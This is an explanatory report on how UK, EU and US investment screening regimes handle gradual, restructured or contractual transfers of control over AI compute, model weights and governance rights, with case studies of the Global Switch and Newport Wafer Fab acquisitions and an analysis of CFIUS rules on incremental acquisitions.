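# Investment Screening of Gradual and Restructured Transfers of Control over AI Compute and Models

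## How investment screening works and how control over AI can move

Investment screening is government review of acquisitions and investments for risks to national security or public order. Under a screening law, a government can clear a deal, attach conditions to it, prohibit it, or make the parties unwind it after completion. Most of these laws apply only when a legally defined change, called a trigger event, takes place. The usual trigger event is a share purchase that takes the buyer's holding past a set percentage. This model works for an ordinary takeover, in which one company buys another on a known date, but it is poorly suited to some of the other ways control over artificial intelligence can move. An investor can build up a holding over several years, a corporate group can shift a data centre from one subsidiary to another, and a developer can move abroad before its owners sell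 it. A customer can also get the use of a model, or of thousands of chips, by contract without buying shares.

Investment screening differs from export control, under which governments license the transfer of listed goods, software and technology to particular destinations or users, whether or not anyone buys a company. It also differs from merger control, in which a competition authority assesses whether combining businesses would harm competition. A single deal may need clearance under both screening and merger control.

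### A takeover from notification to decision

The UK's *National Security and Investment Act 2021* is a useful example because one statute covers every stage. Suppose a foreign software group agrees to buy all the shares of a British company that develops AI for cyber security.

The purchase is a trigger event, which under the Act takes place when a person "gains control" of an entity or an asset. A rise in the buyer's shares or votes from 25% or less to more than 25% is enough, a lower threshold than the everyday meaning of "control" suggests. The buyer's nationality does not affect whether the purchase is a trigger event, although officials will consider any ties to a hostile state when they assess the risk.

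The buyer then has to work out whether it must notify the government. Ministers may review acquisitions in any part of the economy, but notification is compulsory only for targets that carry out certain sensitive activities. The UK Government's *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2025), a consultation paper on the scope of this duty, listed 17 areas, among them AI, computing hardware and data infrastructure. If the target's work falls within the official description of AI, the buyer must notify the government and wait for approval. A buyer that goes ahead without it commits an offence unless it has a reasonable excuse, and the acquisition is legally void.

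Officials in the government's Investment Security Unit first check that the notification is complete, with no statutory time limit. The median time for this check is seven working days for mandatory notifications that the unit accepts and 20 for those it rejects, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026), a law firm's guide to foreign direct investment rules. The minister then has 30 working days to conduct an initial review and either clear the deal or call it in.

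The minister needs only a reasonable suspicion that a deal may create a risk to national security to call it in for a full assessment. The assessment lasts 30 working days. The minister can extend it by 45 working days on a reasonable belief that there is a risk, and for longer if the buyer agrees in writing. Without any agreed extension, the initial review and full assessment can take up to 105 working days, or about five months. Time spent waiting for answers to formal requests for information does not count toward the limit. During the assessment, the minister can also make an interim order against steps that would prejudice the outcome. With an AI company, an obvious use would be to stop the seller from handing over source code early.

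The assessment ends when the minister either gives a final notification, which means no further action, or makes a final order, which can impose conditions, prohibit the deal or unwind it. The standard of proof is higher at this stage. To make a final order, the minister must be satisfied on the balance of probabilities that the deal creates a risk, and must reasonably consider the measures necessary and proportionate.

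Few deals get that far. The government received 1,324 notifications between April 2025 and March 2026, 1,135 of them mandatory, according to Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026), one of several law firm summaries of the government's annual report. Officials reviewed 1,220 notified acquisitions and ministers called in 54, or 4.4%, according to the law firm Bristows. Travers Smith's *NSI Act Annual Report 2026* (2026) gives 44 final notifications and nine final orders for the same period, though some of these will concern deals called in the year before. Only one of the nine orders blocked an acquisition, according to Dechert's *Insights from the Latest UK National Security and Investment Act Report* (2026). The other eight let the deal proceed on conditions, and the law firm Katten lists restrictions on transferring intellectual property or data among the typical conditions.

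Bristows also counts six call-ins of unnotified deals that officials found by monitoring the market. These rest on a look-back power, which lets a government review a transaction after completion. UK ministers can call in a deal up to five years after the trigger event or six months after they become aware of it, whichever comes first. The five-year limit does not apply if the parties were required to notify the deal and did not. The Cabinet Office's *National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2024), a policy statement on how ministers expect to use the call-in power, adds that they assess the risk at the time of their decision, not at the time of the purchase. This could matter a good deal for AI, since a stake in a small laboratory may look harmless when it is bought but alarming three years later.

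Other regimes use a similar sequence with different periods. For example, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1386* (2026) requires member states to provide for an initial review of 45 calendar days, followed by an in-depth investigation where necessary.

### Bright lines and open tests

The 25% threshold is a bright line because anyone with the share register can tell whether a purchase crosses it. The UK has further thresholds at 50% and 75%, as well as an open test of whether an acquisition enables the buyer "materially to influence the policy" of the company. An open test depends on what an investor can do, whatever the size of the holding.

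Clear-cut tests are hard to avoid where the law punishes failure to notify, because a buyer that risks prosecution and a void deal has to be able to tell in advance whether the duty applies. The UK therefore requires notification when a buyer crosses the percentage thresholds or gains enough voting rights to pass or block a class of shareholder resolution. Notification is voluntary when the buyer gains only material influence.

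The percentage acquired is a poor guide to risk, as two hypothetical cases in the Cabinet Office statement show. In the first, an asset manager takes a stake below the 25% threshold in a supplier of strategic importance to UK energy security and gains the right to appoint a director. The buyer seems to pose little danger, but the minister is likely to call the deal in because of what the target does and what the director might influence. In the second, an investor crosses the threshold by going from 15% to 26% of the votes in a financial services company. The minister is unlikely to act because neither the buyer nor the target raises much concern.

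Bright-line rules also bring in many harmless deals. More than 95% of the notified acquisitions in the 2025–26 figures went no further than the initial review. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, in *NSI Act annual report 2025-26*, sees the growing volume as support for existing concerns that the regime is too broad and that reviews start late. The rules don't provide complete certainty either, because the description of the sector may be unclear even though the share threshold is clear. The UK Government asked in its consultation whether companies could assess for themselves if they had to notify, and proposed to exclude companies that only use off-the-shelf AI as a tool in their internal processes.

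An open test can cover rights that a percentage threshold ignores. *The National Security and Investment Act 2021*, a guide by the law firm Shoosmiths, lists options, exclusive commercial rights, intellectual property rights, long-term contracts and the right to appoint directors. The Cabinet Office adds loans, including those that a lender can convert into shares. But an open test leaves parties unsure whether their deal meets it. The law firm Ashfords observes that whether an investor's director can influence a company's strategy depends partly on how the board works in practice and how much the other directors listen. Two investors with identical paperwork could therefore get different results. Parties in doubt can notify voluntarily, as 147 did in 2025–26, or complete the deal and risk a call-in for up to five years.

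### Compute, model weights and governance rights

A buyer might want three things from an AI business: compute, model weights and governance rights. Compute means the chips, data centres and power that developers use to train and run models. Model weights are the numerical parameters of a trained model, and whoever holds a copy can run and modify the model. Governance rights are rights to appoint directors, veto decisions, observe board meetings or receive inside information. A full takeover usually transfers all three at once, but they can also be transferred separately.

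Different parties can control different parts of AI compute. A landlord may own a building and its power connection, while a tenant owns the chips inside and rents them to a developer whose model weights sit on the tenant's servers. A foreign buyer of the building gets neither the chips nor the weights, although it may gain some control over the power supply and physical access. A buyer of the tenant gets the chips and takes over a lease that the landlord can decline to renew.

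The asset categories in the *National Security and Investment Act 2021* follow much the same divisions. They are land, moveable property, and ideas, information or techniques of economic value, including source code, algorithms and software. The Act does not name model weights, but they fit easily in the last category. Selling the building, selling the chips and licensing the weights could each be a separate trigger event, because the Act defines control of an asset very broadly: a person gains it by acquiring a right to use the asset, or to direct its use, to a greater extent than before. However, the duty to notify does not apply to acquisitions of assets.

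Orders covering model weights are harder to enforce than orders covering buildings or chips. Officials can check that a buyer has sold its shares or returned a rack of servers when ordered to. A minister can also order the buyer to delete a set of weights, but no inspection can establish that no copy survives elsewhere, and a divestment order cannot recall one. Enforcement is harder still against a foreign buyer, because a UK order can govern conduct abroad only by UK nationals, people who ordinarily live in the UK, bodies formed under UK law, and those who carry on business in the UK. A foreign buyer that has sold its stake and left the UK with a copy may be none of these. EU legislators reached a similar view about sensitive technology in general. In the recitals to the European Union regulation, they warn of "irreversible access" and argue that sensitive sectors should require approval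 beforehand because intervention after completion is ineffective.

Governance rights can move while the chips and the weights stay where they are. An investor with a board seat and a veto may help to decide who gets a licence, where the company trains its next model and whose chips it buys, without holding a copy of the weights. A licensee may have a full copy of today's weights but no say over the next model. It can also be hard to tell when control moves. An option or a convertible loan may give its holder no votes when it is signed and a large block of votes years later. Under the UK Act, signing such an agreement does not by itself mean that a trigger event is coming; that depends on all the circumstances, including how likely the holder is to use the right.

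### Four routes

The first route is a series of small purchases. Suppose an investor buys 9% of a data-centre operator every year. A law that covered only single purchases of 10% or more would never apply. The UK thresholds apply to the total holding, so the third purchase, from 18% to 27%, and the sixth, from 45% to 54%, are trigger events, but the fourth and fifth do not cross a threshold. An investor can also spread small purchases over many companies and end up with a large part of a sector. The Cabinet Office counts such cumulative acquisitions as a possible risk, but ministers still need a trigger event before they can act.

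A group reorganisation involves no outside buyer. For example, a multinational might own a British AI company through a Dutch holding company, then transfer the shares to another subsidiary in a country whose intelligence services can compel local companies to hand over data. The ultimate owner stays the same, but the new direct shareholder is subject to different laws, which may give a government access it previously lacked. Legislators have had to decide whether such a transfer counts as an investment, and the EU regulation exempts some internal restructurings and covers others.

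In a relocation before a sale, the founders of an AI laboratory might set up a new parent company abroad, transfer the code and weights to it, and move most of the staff. A year later, a foreign technology company buys the new parent. The home government now faces a sale between two foreign parties of technology that has already left the country. The earlier transfer mattered most to that government, but nobody described it as a sale. China's order against Meta's purchase of Manus concerned an AI company that had moved abroad before its sale. UK ministers have some power over the first step, since the Cabinet Office says that transferring technology, intellectual property or expertise to an overseas venture may itself count as an acquisition.

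The last route is a contract that gives access without shares. For example, a foreign company could license a developer's weights and reserve half the capacity of the data centre that runs them, without changing who owns the developer. Two of the Cabinet Office's hypothetical cases come close to this. In the first, a university licenses AI research for robotics to a logistics company whose minority shareholder is an investment firm from a country where the government can access private data. The minister may call the deal in. In the second, a buyer with ties to a hostile country acquires the right to access and use source code behind programs for UK air traffic control. The minister is likely to call this deal in, even though the buyer would not own the code outright. In both cases the minister's power to call in the deal rests on control over an asset, so officials have to find the contract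 themselves unless the parties volunteer the information.

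## Global Switch and Newport Wafer Fab: infrastructure bought in stages

The first of these routes, a series of purchases, has two well-documented examples in Britain. Between December 2016 and August 2019, a group of mainly Chinese investors bought Global Switch, a London-based owner of data centres in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region, in four steps. Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese parent, already held 14% of Newport Wafer Fab, a chip factory in South Wales, when it bought the other 86% in July 2021. The British government did not stop the Global Switch purchases, but 16 months after the Newport deal closed, it ordered Nexperia to sell.

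Global Switch leases space and power to customers who bring their own servers, and Newport Wafer Fab made semiconductors. Neither company trained AI models, but the Global Switch buildings have since become part of the supply of AI compute, and both cases raise the question of what a new owner could later do with a site.

### Global Switch: from 49% to 100%

Aldersgate Investments, part of the investment firm Reuben Brothers, had controlled Global Switch since 2007 and was its only shareholder. The first buyer was Elegant Jubilee, a consortium led by Jiangsu Shagang Group, China's largest private steelmaker. The company's announcements give this sequence:

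| Announced | Buyer | Stake bought | Price | New investors' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 December 2016 | Elegant Jubilee | 49% | £2.4 billion | 49% |
| 29 December 2017 | Elegant Jubilee | 2% | Not announced | 51% |
| 3 July 2018 | Strategic IDC | 24.99% | £2.1 billion | 75.99% |
| 27 August 2019 | Shagang | 24.01% | £1.8 billion | 100% |

The three published prices add up to £6.3 billion. DatacenterDynamics' *China's Shagang buys final quarter Global Switch* gives the same figure for the whole change of ownership, so its total probably leaves out the 2% stake. The 2018 price was £1.8 billion for the shares plus £300 million to Aldersgate.

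Global Switch announced that the 49% stake would give Elegant Jubilee joint control with Aldersgate and two of the six board seats. Global Switch (2018) later described a shareholders' agreement that required the unanimous consent of the main shareholders and the management team for key decisions. That requirement probably dates from 2016, because the 2018 announcement refers to extending an existing agreement. If so, Elegant Jubilee could block key decisions while it was still a minority shareholder.

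The investors also brought Global Switch business. Li Qiang, who assembled the consortium and joined the board, was president of Daily-Tech, a Beijing data-centre company. Global Switch announced at the same time that Daily-Tech had committed to the first stage of a new site in Hong Kong and would be the first major customer at another in Singapore. China Telecom Global, the international arm of China Telecom, would be the end customer at both. Construction in Hong Kong had already begun because of Daily-Tech's commitment there. A review confined to shares and board seats would have missed that a company linked to the buyers influenced where the group built next.

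A year later, Elegant Jubilee bought 2% more and became the majority shareholder. Global Switch (2017) said that the board, the management and the joint control would stay as they were. On paper, the buyer gained little except a stronger position if the shareholders' agreement ever ended. But the purchase was "technically" a change of control under the terms of some of the company's older bonds, so holders of £350 million, €303.6 million and A$12.9 million of notes gained the right to ask for their money back. The bonds' bright-line test was met although nothing had changed in how the company was run. An open test of influence might well not have covered the purchase.

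The buyer in July 2018 was a new vehicle, the British Virgin Islands company Strategic IDC. Its 24.99% came with a right to appoint a director and a say in decisions that required unanimity. Shagang and AVIC Trust, two of the investors behind Elegant Jubilee, had also put money into Strategic IDC. Li Qiang, by then the chairman of Global Switch, raised his personal stake from 0.7% to 4.8% in the same deal. The two consortia together held 75.99%, leaving Aldersgate with 24.01%. Whether a government would treat this as a 24.99% purchase or as part of a 75.99% bloc depends on its rule for aggregating the holdings of connected investors.

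Aldersgate sold its remaining shares in August 2019. Its two directors resigned, three Shagang representatives joined the board, and Li Qiang kept his seat. A new shareholders' agreement also took effect. Global Switch (2019) reported Shagang's stake as 49.9% on a "look through" basis, which counts the shares it held indirectly through the consortia. By subtraction, Shagang had held about 25.9% before. The first and last purchases changed control the most, because the 2016 purchase gave the investors the power to block decisions and the 2019 purchase removed the only outside shareholder who could block theirs.

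### What Britain and Australia did about it

Britain had no dedicated investment screening law in these years. Ministers could intervene in a merger on national security grounds under the Enterprise Act 2002, which mainly deals with competition. A 49% stake with joint control would probably have counted as a merger if the company's British sales or market share were large enough.

The government also had grounds for a review. Global Switch listed government organisations among its customers in 2016, and British political figures raised concerns as soon as news of the planned purchase broke that September, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Chinese investors gain control of Global Switch*. One critic quoted in the article wanted a law to prevent Chinese control of the company but expected the government to refuse because it wanted inward investment. Ministers did not block any of the four purchases.

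Global Switch offered a Security Control Agreement, signed by the new investors, that restricts physical access to its data centres. It also said that its sites followed guidance from the UK Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure, a government advisory body.

A British review of the 2% purchase in 2017 would have had little new to examine. The case for a review was stronger in 2019, because Aldersgate's exit removed a check on the other investors that ministers might have relied on in 2016. Ministers cannot use the present Act against any of these purchases, because it covers only deals completed on or after 12 November 2020.

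Australia intervened at the first step. Its Foreign Investment Review Board, which advises the government on foreign investment, imposed conditions on the 2016 deal, according to Allens (2024), the law firm that later advised Global Switch on the sale of its Australian business. Global Switch had to run its two Sydney data centres as a separate, ring-fenced business. The former owner kept legal ownership, while Global Switch kept the economic interest. Global Switch Australia's *Modern Slavery Statement* accordingly names Aldersgate as the ultimate owner. (Allens describes the 2016 stake as a majority, but the company's own announcement gives 49%.)

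This arrangement had an advantage over a share threshold because it separated the Sydney business from its parent at the outset, so the protection did not depend on officials catching each later purchase. Aldersgate still held legal title to the Sydney business after selling its last share in the parent.

The ring-fence did not satisfy the Australian government as a customer, however. In about 2020 the government barred federal agencies from using the Sydney sites over data security concerns, according to Reuters' *HMC Capital to buy data centre group Global Switch Australia* (2024). *China-linked investors offload Sydney data centre for $2b*, by How, also reports that the government cited national security when it told agencies to stop using the company.

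The Department of Defence had the most to move. Stoago's *What does Global Switch Property (Australia) Pty Limited do*, a third-party compilation of government contracts, lists 20 Defence contracts worth A$118.8 million, about 90% of federal spending with the company since 2012. Federal contracts totalled A$55.6 million in 2020, then fell to one small contract a year. The only other agency listed spent A$12.4 million over the whole period, so Defence accounted for at least A$43 million of the 2020 total. One explanation is that the department paid to stay on while it arranged to leave. The totals do not show when its data left Sydney, or whether all of it has.

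### Who owns the data centres now

The Australian asset manager HMC Capital bought the Sydney sites in December 2024. It had agreed in October to pay A$1.937 billion, net of A$184 million in cash (HMC Capital, 2024). With the cash included, the price was the A$2.12 billion that Global Switch (2024) announced. HMC planned to put the sites into DigiCo REIT, a new property trust listed on the Australian stock exchange. In a November announcement, HMC Capital (2024) expected to own about 18% of the trust after the flotation.

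The rest of the group has sites in London, Paris, Frankfurt, Amsterdam, Madrid, Singapore and Hong Kong, and appears to remain under Shagang's control. Global Switch's *Change to Board of Directors* (2025) names Shen Bin, who controls Shagang, as the company's ultimate controlling party. Private Equity Wire's *SC Capital circles Global Switch in potential $5bn data centre deal* calls Shagang the majority owner, although its stake was 49.9% in 2019. Shagang may have bought more shares since, but a 49.9% shareholder can also control a company if the other shareholders are divided or follow its lead.

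The shareholders have been trying to sell since 2022, according to Global Switch's *Annual Report & Financial Statements for the year ended 31 December 2023* (2025). Private Equity Wire, citing Reuters, reported preliminary talks with SC Capital Partners, a Singapore investment manager, at a value of $4 billion to $5 billion. In February, Global Switch (2026) referred to its shareholders' divestments but named only the Australian sale.

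### Newport Wafer Fab: a purchase undone

Nexperia raised its stake in Newport Wafer Fab from 14% to 100% on 5 July 2021, according to the UK government's *Publication of notice of Final Order* (2022). Full ownership let it decide what the factory made, whom it worked with and where its technical knowledge went.

The government reviewed the deal before it had its present powers. The Prime Minister ordered a review in 2021, according to Silicon UK's *UK Government Blocks Newport Wafer Fab Acquisition, Citing National Security*. Nexperia maintains that two security reviews cleared the purchase, as TelecomTV's *UK government overturns sale of Newport Wafer Fab on national security grounds* reports. The *National Security and Investment Act 2021* came fully into force on 4 January 2022 and gave ministers their look-back power, which they had six months to use on Newport.

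Pressure to do so came from Parliament's Foreign Affairs Committee and Washington. On 19 April 2022, nine members of the US Congress urged President Biden to prevent the takeover, according to Linklaters' *Newport Wafer Fab*. They suggested that the United States might reconsider the UK's favoured status under US screening rules if the UK cleared the deal.

Kwasi Kwarteng, then Business Secretary, called in the purchase on 25 May, as the UK government's *Newport Wafer Fab acquisition called-in for national security assessment* records. He had about six weeks left to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Reflections on the UK Government's Decision to Unwind Nexperia's Acquisition*. The government extended the review in July and postponed its decision again in September and October. Grant Shapps, by then Business Secretary, made the final order on 16 November. The order was the UK's first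 use of its retrospective powers to require the divestment of a completed corporate acquisition, according to Arnold & Porter's *UK Government Unwinds Chinese Acquisition of Welsh Wafers* (2022).

The order required Nexperia to sell at least 86% of the company, the same share it had bought in July 2021. The notice cites the rise to 75% or more of the shares as the trigger event, although the purchase also crossed the 25% and 50% thresholds. Nexperia already held 14% before that event, so the order let it keep that stake. Nexperia could also sell everything, which would suit a buyer who wanted full ownership.

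Shapps gave two reasons. First, the factory might reintroduce work on compound semiconductors, and the resulting technology and know-how could undermine UK capabilities. These chips are made from combinations of elements, such as gallium and nitrogen, instead of silicon alone. Second, the factory's location could give its owner access to technical expertise in the South Wales semiconductor cluster, and links with the site could prevent the cluster from taking part in future projects relevant to national security.

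Both risks concern what might happen at the site later, and a review in 2021 could probably have identified them. The word "reintroduction" implies that Newport had done compound semiconductor work before, and the factory was in the same place. Ministers may have had intelligence that they could not publish, but the main public changes between 2021 and 2022 were the new Act and the political pressure. The 14% stake would have given ministers weaker grounds to intervene, unless it came with contractual rights over production or technology.

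Nexperia rejected the security concerns and said it would challenge the order. According to Evertiq, the company had offered to stay out of the compound semiconductor activities in question and to give the government direct control and a role in managing the site. The first promise would have needed monitoring for as long as Nexperia owned the factory. It would also have done little about the second risk, which arose from Nexperia's presence in the cluster.

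Despite the challenge, Nexperia agreed in November 2023 to sell the factory to Vishay Intertechnology, an American chipmaker, for $177 million, and the deal closed in March 2024. By then Nexperia had owned the whole factory for 32 months, and the sale could not undo any transfer of know-how during that time.

### What carries over to AI compute

Global Switch talked mainly about telecoms and internet customers when it announced the 2016 investment. Eight years later, its London campus housed more than 10,000 Nvidia H100 and H200 AI chips, according to its *Update on Capital Raising Activity* (2024). The company called this one of the largest high-performance computing deployments in the UK. A 2016 review limited to existing tenants would probably not have covered AI compute.

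Physical access is the most obvious concern that carries over. Global Switch says customers keep their servers in their own secure cages, which neither the company nor its investors can enter. If so, the owner cannot simply copy a tenant's model weights, but it could still halt a training run by cutting the power or cooling. The security of the cages also depends on the people who guard and maintain the site, who ultimately work for the owner.

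Tenants' data raises a similar problem. Global Switch says that it has no access to customers' data because it provides no IT services, yet Australia told its agencies to leave. Global Switch's *Annual Report and Financial Statements for the year ended 31 December 2021* (2025) also acknowledged concerns about the company's ownership from "certain Western customers and prospects", although occupancy rose moderately that year. An AI developer with the same concerns can also leave, but it would need another building with enough power and cooling for its chips.

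Control over expansion gets less attention, but it may matter more for AI. In its 2023 accounts, Global Switch described plans for new data centres in London, Amsterdam, Madrid, Paris and Frankfurt. AI customers accounted for 60% of the capacity already committed at the Amsterdam site. In London, the company has secured access to 224 MVA of power over five years, in a market it calls "highly supply-constrained". By February 2026, it had sold the vast majority of its capacity worldwide.

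When power is this scarce, the owner of a site with a grid connection can decide which developer gets the next block of capacity, or whether to build it at all, without needing access to the servers. The company's descriptions of the Security Control Agreement cover access and site security but do not mention such decisions. Commercial interest offers some protection, since an owner who turned away paying tenants would lose money, and Global Switch seeks business from both Western and Far Eastern cloud companies. But in the Newport case, ministers acted on the possibility that Nexperia might keep the South Wales cluster out of a national project, without waiting for evidence that it had done so. A government could make the same argument about a data-centre campus that holds much of a city's spare power.

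## The United States: further purchases after a first approval

In both British cases, the buyers already held a stake when they made their last purchase. American law has a specific rule for this situation, under which a foreign investor cleared to control an American business can usually buy the rest of it without another review, however long it waits and however much the business has changed.

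The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies chaired by the Treasury Department, gives this clearance. CFIUS can clear a deal, attach conditions to it or refer it to the President, who can prohibit it or order the buyer to sell. Most filings are voluntary. The parties can submit a short declaration, which CFIUS must answer within 30 days, or a full notice, which leads to a 45-day review and, if CFIUS needs more time, an investigation of up to 45 days.

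CFIUS has no time limit for calling in a transaction, according to HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026), whereas UK ministers usually have no more than five years. Parties file voluntarily mainly for the "safe harbor" that comes with clearance. In its report for 2025, CFIUS explains that neither it nor the President will review a cleared transaction again except in specific circumstances, such as a material misstatement by the parties or a material breach of the conditions they accepted.

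### When a further purchase escapes review

The safe harbor protects only the transaction that CFIUS cleared. The rule on incremental acquisitions, 31 CFR 800.305, extends the protection to later ones. Its text, which appears in CustomsMobile's *Transactions that are covered control transactions*, exempts a purchase of additional shares, or a change in the investor's rights, on three conditions:

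- The investor, or a company it wholly owns, acquired direct control of the American business in an earlier transaction.
- CFIUS reviewed that transaction and concluded all action on it.
- No other foreign person takes part in the new transaction without having acquired control in the earlier one.

A purchase that meets these conditions is not a "covered transaction", the term for a deal within CFIUS's jurisdiction, so CFIUS cannot review it and the investor does not have to file.

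In the regulation's example, a foreign company, Corporation A, buys 40% of the votes in an American business, Corporation B, along with important rights. The companies notify CFIUS, which finds that the deal falls under its control rules and clears it. Three years later, A buys the other 60%. CFIUS has no jurisdiction over this second purchase because A already had control. The result should be the same if A bought the 60% in six instalments or waited ten years.

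In the example, the documents for the first deal also gave no indication that A's stake might grow. The rule itself doesn't include this condition. The detail probably distinguishes the example from a deal in which the parties had already agreed on the later purchase, since CFIUS could then have considered both steps in its first review.

The exemption does not apply if A never notified the first purchase, and CFIUS could then review both purchases. The word "direct" may also exclude an investor that gained control only by buying the American company's foreign parent and later buys shares in the American company itself.

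An investor that CFIUS cleared for a non-controlling stake gets much less protection. CFIUS can review a non-controlling investment as a "covered investment" if the target is a "TID U.S. business", meaning one that works with certain critical technologies, infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The investment must also give the investor access to material non-public technical information, a board or observer seat, or involvement in substantive decisions about the sensitive technology, infrastructure or data. Qualifying investors from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, called "excepted investors", are exempt from these rules but not from reviews of control.

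The regulations work through several sequences of purchases:

| Cleared first purchase | Later transaction | Can CFIUS review the later one? |
|---|---|---|
| 40%, with control | The same investor buys the other 60% | No |
| 40%, with control | A sister company buys the other 60% | Possibly |
| 4% of a TID business, with a board observer | 5% more, with no new rights | No |
| 4% of a TID business, with access to non-public information | 5% more, with a board seat | Yes |

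If two minority investors each go from 4% to 9% and only one gets a board seat with the purchase, CFIUS can review only that investor's purchase. The board seat is a new right, and the increase in percentage makes no difference.

If Global Switch had been an American company, this rule would probably have exempted only the second of its four share sales from review. Elegant Jubilee probably gained control with its first 49%, because it could block key decisions. Clearance of that purchase would have exempted the 2% it bought a year later. The 24.99% purchase would have remained open to review because Strategic IDC was a new foreign buyer, even though it shared some of Elegant Jubilee's backers. The purchase of the last 24.01% would probably have remained open too, because its buyer, Shagang, had previously held its interest through consortia it did not wholly own. CFIUS could therefore have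 examined the exit of the last outside shareholder, but only because the investors had used different companies. If Elegant Jubilee had made all four purchases, clearance of the first would have exempted the other three.

### Control without a percentage

The exemption's reach depends on when an investor first gains control, and the American definition of control has no minimum percentage. Control is the power to determine, direct or decide important matters affecting a business, whether or not the investor uses that power. An investor can gain it through a majority of the votes, a dominant minority stake, board seats, a special share or a contract. Important matters include selling the main assets, closing or moving facilities, and ending significant contracts.

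The regulation's examples show that this test is flexible. A buyer with only 9% of the votes gains control if a contract gives it power over important matters. CFIUS can review a purchase of 50% of a company even if the buyer promises not to use its votes for ten years, because the purchase could still result in control. If two companies each own half of a joint venture and each can veto important decisions, both have control.

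This broad definition of control lets CFIUS intervene early, but it also allows the exemption for later purchases to start early. A joint owner with a veto can stop its partner from acting but cannot run the business alone. If CFIUS clears that position as control, the owner can later buy out its partner and gain sole control without another review. At an AI developer, an owner that could only block the sale of a model when CFIUS approved its stake could later order a sale. This is probably the largest gap in the American rules for gradual transfers.

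The control rules do not cover a foreign investor that holds up to 10% of the votes and bought them solely for passive investment. An investor with 5% and one of 11 board seats is not passive, but whether it has control depends on its rights as a whole.

### Rights, options and staged closings

An investor can also gain influence without buying more shares. Suppose a foreign fund owns 8% of an AI chip designer and has no special rights. The company then amends its shareholders' agreement to give the fund a board seat. A change in rights is a covered transaction if it could give an existing investor control or turn its holding into a covered investment.

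The parties may even have to report such a change in advance. eCFR's *Mandatory declarations* requires a filing when the target makes or develops a critical technology that would need an American licence for export to the investor. It also requires one for some investors with foreign government backing, generally when the government holds at least 49% of the investor and the investor is acquiring at least 25% of a TID business.

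CFIUS has to decide when to count the rights that an investor may later gain through options or convertible debt. It considers how soon conversion is likely, whether the investor controls the timing, and whether the resulting stake can reasonably be calculated. If an investor can convert its debt into 50% of a company after six months at its sole discretion, CFIUS may consider the 50% from the outset. If conversion depends on an event outside the investor's control and the number of shares can't yet be calculated, CFIUS will disregard the debt until conversion is imminent. Start-ups often raise early money through instruments that convert at a price set in a later funding round, so in many AI cases CFIUS would probably have to wait to count the investor's future rights.

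An investor that holds 10% of a company can also obtain a contractual right to buy enough new shares to stay at 10% as the company issues more. This agreement is not by itself a covered control transaction. An investor can therefore keep the same percentage of a fast-growing AI developer while its stake becomes many times more valuable and important.

CFIUS cannot normally review foreign loans, even when the lender takes security over the borrower's assets. It will accept a filing on an ordinary loan only when a default or some other condition creates a significant possibility that the lender will gain control or other reviewable rights. A foreign bank that lends against an American data-centre business could become its owner years after making the loan, and CFIUS would examine the transfer then. If a loan to a TID business gives the lender dividends and one of 15 board seats, it is a covered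 investment from the start, because these are shareholders' rights.

Some investors used to take shares first and postpone their board seats and other rights until CFIUS had cleared the deal. In May 2023, the Treasury Department published guidance that made this harder when filing is mandatory. Mandatory filings are due 30 days before completion, which the guidance defines as the first transfer of any ownership interest. If a buyer takes 25% on 1 July and receives control rights later, the parties must file by 1 June. The guidance treats the stages of a single deal as one transaction, but not separate deals that an investor negotiates years apart.

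CFIUS can also review a transaction or arrangement if the parties structured it to evade review, for example if a foreign company paid an American to buy shares on its behalf. This power is less useful against slow accumulation, because a series of purchases usually has a commercial explanation and CFIUS would need evidence that the parties intended to evade review. If the investor misled CFIUS about its plans in the first review, it would probably be easier to reopen that review for a material misstatement.

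### Transfers within a corporate group

The regulation's list of transactions outside the control rules does not include internal reorganisations. The rule on incremental acquisitions helps only some corporate groups. In one of its examples, Corporation Y owns all of Corporations A and X. CFIUS clears A's purchase of 40% of an American business, and three years later X buys the other 60%. CFIUS may be able to review the later purchase even though both buyers have the same parent.

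The regulation is unclear about which related companies qualify. Read literally, the exemption covers a buyer that wholly owns the company that made the first acquisition, so Y could buy the 60% itself. But the example's explanation is that A does not wholly own X, which suggests that a subsidiary of A could also use the exemption. Sister companies do not qualify on either reading. A group is safest if the original buyer makes any later purchases.

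A simple transfer of A's existing shares to X, a new holding company, raises a similar problem. The control rules cover transfers of control of an American business from one foreign person to another, and X is legally a different person from A. The regulation's example of such a transfer involves unrelated companies, but the text does not exclude related ones. CFIUS would often have little reason to act unless X were in a country whose government could demand data from it.

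The new location can also make a filing compulsory if the American business develops critical technology, because the requirement depends on whether exporting that technology to the buyer would need a licence. This depends partly on the direct buyer's principal place of business. A group could therefore have to file when it moves its shares from a subsidiary in one country to a subsidiary in another, provided the move is a covered transaction. A major shareholder's country can also make filing compulsory. In one example, exports to the buyer's own country need no licence, but filing is compulsory because exports to the country of a shareholder with 25% of the buyer do.

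### Model weights and AI data centres

CFIUS can review a foreign takeover of any American business, including an AI developer or data-centre operator. The lists of critical technologies and infrastructure matter mainly for minority stakes and compulsory filings.

For model weights, the answer depends on export controls. The CFIUS regulations define critical technologies largely by reference to export-control lists, including items that the Commerce Department controls for regional stability. In January 2025, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the AI Diffusion Rule, which added entry 4E091 for model weights, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. BIS's official summary limits the control to certain advanced "closed-weight" models, whose developers have not published the weights. The entry applied to models trained with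 more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Because BIS controlled these weights for regional stability, they met the CFIUS definition of critical technology.

The Commerce Department announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not repeal the rule. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit office, found a year later that the rule was still in effect. A developer with weights above the threshold was arguably still producing a critical technology, so a small foreign investment with a board seat could require a CFIUS filing. Yet the Commerce Department had told its staff not to enforce the licence requirement if the developer exported those weights.

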